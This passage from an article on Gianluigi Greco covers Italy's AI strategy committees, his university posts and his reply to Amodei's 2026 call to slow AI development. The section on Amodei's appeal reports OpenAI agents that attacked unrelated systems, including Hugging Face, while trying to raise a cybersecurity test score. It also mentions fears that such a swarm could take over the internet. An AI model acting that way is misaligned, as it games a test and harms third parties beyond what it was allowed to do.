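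Greco set out the same priorities in his statement on publication day. In AgID's English version (2024), he said that the strategy "frames artificial intelligence as a concrete driver of development for our country". He also said that it built on Italy's particular strengths and promoted transparent, reliable systems in line with the country's values. He did not mention funding or say which of the 27 actions should come first. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) carries the same statement in Italian.

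### Money, targets and the bodies in charge

Funding was a concern before the committee had finished its work. The Conferenza delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023), which represents Italy's regional governments, welcomed the committee that December and wanted a strategy that kept pace with other countries' large investments. The committee agreed that Italian research needed funding comparable to levels abroad, but the strategy includes no total budget and no amount for the foundation's fund. An advisory committee could not allocate public money, so the government shares responsibility for that gap. In a later interview with il Giornale about the AI law, a government representative, apparently Butti, confirmed a plan to invest a billion euros, mostly in young Italian start-ups.

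The targets are also vague. The committee wrote that it had given every action a numerical indicator and a target value, but the published descriptions of the actions include neither. The closest thing to a published target is the forty doctoral scholarships. Each broad area has measures, such as the number of AI start-ups or the number of non-computing degrees that teach AI, but no target figures.

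The committee chose to monitor only whether actions achieved their aims, not whether they were worth the cost. A panel of experts would assess progress by the Delphi method, in which they answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. This method can produce a considered judgement, but without targets agreed in advance, the panel would have to decide for itself what counted as good progress.

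The committee was more definite about who should enforce the AI Act in Italy. It recommended a specialised agency that would work closely with the national cybersecurity agency (ACN) but be independent of it, because the two would apply different laws and need different expertise. The government instead gave the task to two existing agencies, AgID and the ACN. Asked why, the representative who spoke to il Giornale called it a political choice.

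The digital rights group Hermes Center (2025) criticised the government's bill over the independence of these authorities, citing an official opinion that reminded Italy how independent European law requires them to be. This criticism was not aimed at Greco's committee, whose own proposal would at least have kept the new agency separate from the ACN.

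## Rector, second government committee and public views on AI risk, 2025 to December 2026

Greco became rector of Unical in October 2025, succeeding Nicola Leone, his co-author on the early database papers. Università Mediterranea, in Reggio Calabria, published a notice congratulating him on his election and saying farewell to Leone, but it doesn't give the election date or the vote count. The month comes from *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale. I rettori italiani scelgono Gianluigi Greco* (2025), an admiring Prima Pagina News article of 28 November, which says he had been rector since the previous month. Calabrò (2026), in *Università della Calabria, il Rettore Greco presenta il bilancio del 2026*, wrote on 20 October that his first year had just ended and that he was due to give the university a public account of it on 30 October.

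Before becoming rector, Greco had coordinated the academic senate's teaching committee and led another committee that defined and monitored Unical's strategic policies, according to *Gianluigi Greco is the new Rector of the University of Calabria*, a notice from EUPeace, an alliance of European universities. In a November 2026 interview with CalabriaNews24, he talked at length about student welfare, saying that the university had housed about two thousand students from outside the area in the previous academic year and was adding counsellors to its psychological service.

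### National and international posts

A month after Greco took office, Laura Ramaciotti, president of the rectors' conference (CRUI), put him in charge of its commission on digital strategies, also known as the ICT commission. The commission develops shared ways of using new technology, helps universities adopt software and hardware, and promotes agreements with suppliers, according to Prima Pagina News. In October 2026 Greco spoke as its coordinator at a conference on higher education, where he discussed how AI can make learning easier for students and teachers, according to Zazoom's *Greco Crui* (2026).

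His AIxIA presidency ended soon after the rectorship began. Members voted for a new board on 26 and 27 November 2025, according to AIxIA's news page. The board took office on 1 January 2026 and at its first meeting elected as president Andrea Orlandini, a robotics researcher at the CNR who had chaired AIxIA's 2023 conference in Rome. AIxIA announced the result on 13 January. It gave no reason for the change and noted only that Greco was now a rector. He had been president for four years, and AIxIA organised the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in his final year.

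Greco also belongs to the Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Government of Canada lists seven Italian members, including Maria Chiara Carrozza and Rita Cucchiara from the 2023 committee and Mario Nobile, the head of AgID. Greco probably joined between October 2024, the date of a report mentioned in Carrozza's biography, and his start as rector, since his own biography still lists him as head of department and president of AIxIA.

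### The 2026 committee

Law 132/2025, Italy's AI law of 23 September 2025, introduced a requirement that an interministerial committee approve the national AI strategy at least every two years. The prime minister's office must prepare and update the strategy in agreement with the two national AI authorities, AgID and the ACN. It must also consult the ministers for enterprise (on industrial policy), universities (on education and research) and defence (on systems with both civilian and military uses). The article sets no start date for the first two-year period. If it began when the previous strategy was published in July 2024, it ended about a month after the second government committee first met.

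The decree that created the committee, published by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, records who proposed some members. On 10 February 2026 Alessio Butti, still the undersecretary in charge of AI policy, wrote to the prime minister about the update and asked for names of experts. He then asked the three ministries for one name each. The defence ministry answered last, on 5 May, and Butti signed the decree the next day on the prime minister's behalf. An undersecretary in the prime minister's office had also named an official from its legal department. The decree doesn't record who proposed the other nine members, including Greco.

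| Member | Role or affiliation in the decree | On the 2023 committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Greco | Coordinator | Yes, as coordinator |
| Rosita D'Angiolella | Legal department, prime minister's office | No |
| Giorgio Maria Tosi Beleffi | Enterprise ministry | No |
| Valentina Cardinale | University and research ministry | No |
| Barbara Caputo | Defence ministry | No |
| Paolo Benanti | Gregorian University | Yes |
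| Marco Camisani Calzolari | Institutional communication | Yes |
| Giuliano Noci | Polytechnic University of Milan | Yes |
| Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta | University of Milano-Bicocca | Yes |
| Emilio Tosi | University of Milano-Bicocca | No |
| Andrea Orlandini | President of AIxIA | No |
| Andrea Lenzi | President of the CNR | No |
| Rebecca Montanari | University of Bologna | No |

Five of the thirteen served on the 2023 committee. Lenzi holds the post Carrozza held then, and Orlandini the one Greco held. The main difference is that four members represent ministries or the prime minister's office, whereas AgID identified no one on the first committee as such a representative. The two members who worked abroad, in New York and Lausanne, did not return. Neither did Cucchiara, who has since become rector at Modena and Reggio Emilia, according to CRUI's *Cucchiara Rita*.

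Ministries could make the proposals easier to carry out because they control money and staff, and the first strategy had no total budget or published targets. But the committee still only advises, and it works directly under Butti. The decree lists nobody as representing an AI company or an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

Members receive no fees or expenses. They may question companies, researchers, local authorities and unions, and may ask public or private bodies for free studies. Official secrecy covers this work and members must sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which companies have supplied evidence or what those companies asked for. The decree's only safeguard is that the government may change the membership, for instance if a potential conflict of interest arises.

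The committee first met on 18 June 2026, with Butti attending. He wanted a strategy that would turn the opportunities in Law 132/2025 and the European AI Act into "concrete development, trust and responsible innovation", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*. The committee must finish by 31 January 2027, although Butti can reactivate it afterwards on his own initiative. No new strategy appears to have come out by early December 2026.

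Most criticism of the committee has been part of wider criticism of the government. In June, InsideOver's *Dati biometrici per la polizia e Palantir italiane* ("Biometric data for the police and Italian Palantirs", a reference to the American data-analysis company) presented the committee as the first sign of what the governing centre-right meant by an AI "strategy", a word the magazine put in quotation marks. Judging by the headline, the article seems to have been aimed at the government's overall approach rather than at Greco.

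The cabinet also approved a separate decree in June to adapt Italian law to the AI Act. The decree introduces minimum AI content in higher education, according to Bosco's *IA, il governo affida a università e ricerca la regia* (2026). Greco's first committee had proposed something similar, an introductory AI course in every degree, but Bosco does not connect the two.

### Amodei's appeal and Greco's answer

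On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked for slower improvement in what AI models can do, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He did not ask for a halt, and expected that progress would "still seem fast".

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Berkowitz's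 *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reported that Amodei feared such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and he asked other companies to do the same. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, paying serious attention to the problem of verifying compliance, according to il Giornale's *Amodei e Altman, appello globale sull'IA* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him.

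Greco's answer appeared three days later in Ntacalabria.it's *Intelligenza artificiale, rallentare sviluppo è velleitario* (2026). *Velleitario* describes an ambition that someone lacks the means to achieve. The article paraphrases him throughout. Its headline calls a slowdown *velleitario*, but the text says only that a pause or slowdown "could" turn out that way.

Greco credited Amodei with bringing the subject to a wider public and accepted that the risks were as real as the opportunities. But he thought the way innovation works around the world made technological progress hard to stop, so it was better to steer it towards solutions that offered stronger guarantees. He favoured open-weight models among these, because scientists can examine them and find weaknesses quickly. He also wanted independent checks, clear rules and widespread AI skills. He thought Europe had already taken this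 path and that other countries should converge on it. He saw keeping people at the centre as a condition that gives technological development its value, not as a restriction on it.

Other critics of the appeal focused on Amodei's motives. Il Post's *C'è da fidarsi dell'appello sulla sicurezza delle AI?* (2026) pointed to the economic and competitive interests behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Greco's reported objection was about feasibility, so it would apply even if Amodei were sincere.

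### Is a slowdown unrealistic?

Greco's reported comments don't explain in detail why a slowdown would fail. The usual explanation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios applied to the AI companies in July. It is also a game of the kind Greco has studied since his doctorate. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and one company's payoffs are as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

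| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. The only pure Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which gives each a payoff of 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because each company still gains by breaking it.

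An enforced agreement can change the result. If a company caught racing loses 2, and inspectors always catch it, racing brings 2 or −1, and slowing down is better in both cases. If inspectors catch only some violations, the average penalty shrinks, and with these numbers slowing down is still better only if they catch more than half. Whether a slowdown is realistic therefore depends largely on how well outsiders can detect a breach and who can punish it.

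Advocates of a slowdown have recognised this. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The request supports Greco in one respect, since it implies that adequate tools did not yet exist. But it undermines the idea that a slowdown is impossible in principle, because governments and companies can work on such tools.

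Companies have also slowed down on their own. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and in August the company said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. One company's decisions about its own work are poor evidence that rivals would keep a general agreement. The evidence is weaker still for an agreement that includes authoritarian governments, and Amodei himself qualified that part of his plan. Greco's scepticism is more convincing about a worldwide slowdown than about one among a few companies under the same government.

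His own programme would face some of the same difficulties, because international convergence on rules also requires rival governments to cooperate, and independent checks also require access to companies' systems. He could answer that countries would give up less under testing rules than under a slowdown, and so would agree to them more easily, but he has not made this argument in his reported statements.

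Effective checks could also cause delays. If an independent evaluator finds a model dangerous and the rules forbid its release until the developer fixes it, development slows for at least that model. According to Berkowitz, Anthropic asked after the appeal for a law with compulsory testing and the power to block unsafe models. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argued that the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern the technology. That is close to Greco's view that innovation needs direction, so the two men may disagree less than the word *velleitario* suggests. That depends on whether Greco would let a failed check stop a model, which he has not said publicly.

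### The case for and against open weights

The strength of Greco's argument is that people who run an open-weight model can examine it without its developer's permission. A university can test it in ways the developer never thought of, repeat another team's experiment on the same model, and publish the results even if they embarrass the developer. In its 2023 open letter, AIxIA complained that small companies could not correct faults inside other companies' models. Open weights answer that complaint, because a company that has them can retrain the model itself. The letter's other complaint, about training data, still stands, because a developer can publish the weights and keep the data secret.

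However, finding a fault is easier than removing it from every copy. The developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it for all users at once. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot recall it, and anyone with the necessary skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Researchers who publish a weakness in such a model may therefore help attackers as well as defenders.

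The dispute is partly about which models should be open. In July, technology companies and others had published a letter in support of open weights. Anthropic did not sign it and responded three days later, as the software developer Simon Willison recounts. It said that it had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. It worried mainly that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, but also that people would misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. In his reported comments, Greco doesn't distinguish between models with and without dangerous capabilities. A preference for open weights also doesn't address the advanced models that companies keep closed, which were the main subject of Amodei's appeal.

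Amodei's outside evaluators could also provide independent scrutiny. They could examine a company's safety procedures and report incidents, which nobody can learn about from a model's weights. But anyone can download an open model, while the company decides which evaluators to admit unless the law does. Greco's call for independent checks is broad enough to include both methods.

### Human error and loss of control

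About a week after his reply to Amodei, Greco spoke about AI and safety at a lecture that the trade union UIL organised on the Rende campus. According to CalabriaNews24's *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco*, he concentrated on mistakes by the people who design and use AI, and warned that more advanced systems could make the consequences more serious than before. He said people therefore had to be able to verify and control the systems, and it had to be clear who was responsible for them. He described AI mainly as a support for human work, which could take over repetitive or exhausting tasks and leave people more time for judgement, creativity and relationships.

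He also asked his audience to separate media attention from what the technology can do, and not to credit AI systems with abilities that still depend on human design and use. His position resembles that of the government, whose university minister, Anna Maria Bernini, had called AI "an object of use, not a subject of law" in June, as Bosco reported.

Emphasizing human responsibility has practical advantages. A hospital that buys a faulty diagnostic system needs to know whether the developer, the installer or its own staff is responsible, and a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test more carefully. Greco's view also fits the OpenAI incident, since people designed the agents and gave them a goal, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. People who worry about loss of control have cases like this in mind, in which a system causes harm that its designers neither intended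 nor foresaw, and perhaps cannot stop. Assigning responsibility afterwards helps only if the damage is limited enough for someone to repair or pay for it.

In his reported comments from September, Greco didn't discuss that possibility, the use of AI to build biological weapons, how fast AI might improve itself, or any level of danger at which he would want development to stop. Both articles are short local news reports, so he may have said more than they included.

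His other speeches in 2026 add little on the subject. On 8 June he lectured to about 800 heads and managers at the Bank of Italy on leadership as the ability to listen and relate to others, and on the challenges leaders will face in the age of AI. Odnako's *Artificial intelligence and leadership, Bank of Italy entrusts the rector of Unical* (2026) mentions no views on AI risk. He was also due to give the opening lecture at the Istituto Teologico Calabro, a theological college in Catanzaro, on 3 December. InfoOggi's *Il Magnifico Rettore dell'UNICAL, all'Istituto Teologico Calabro in Catanzaro* (2026) announced the lecture two weeks beforehand, but no report of what he said seems to have appeared by 5 December.
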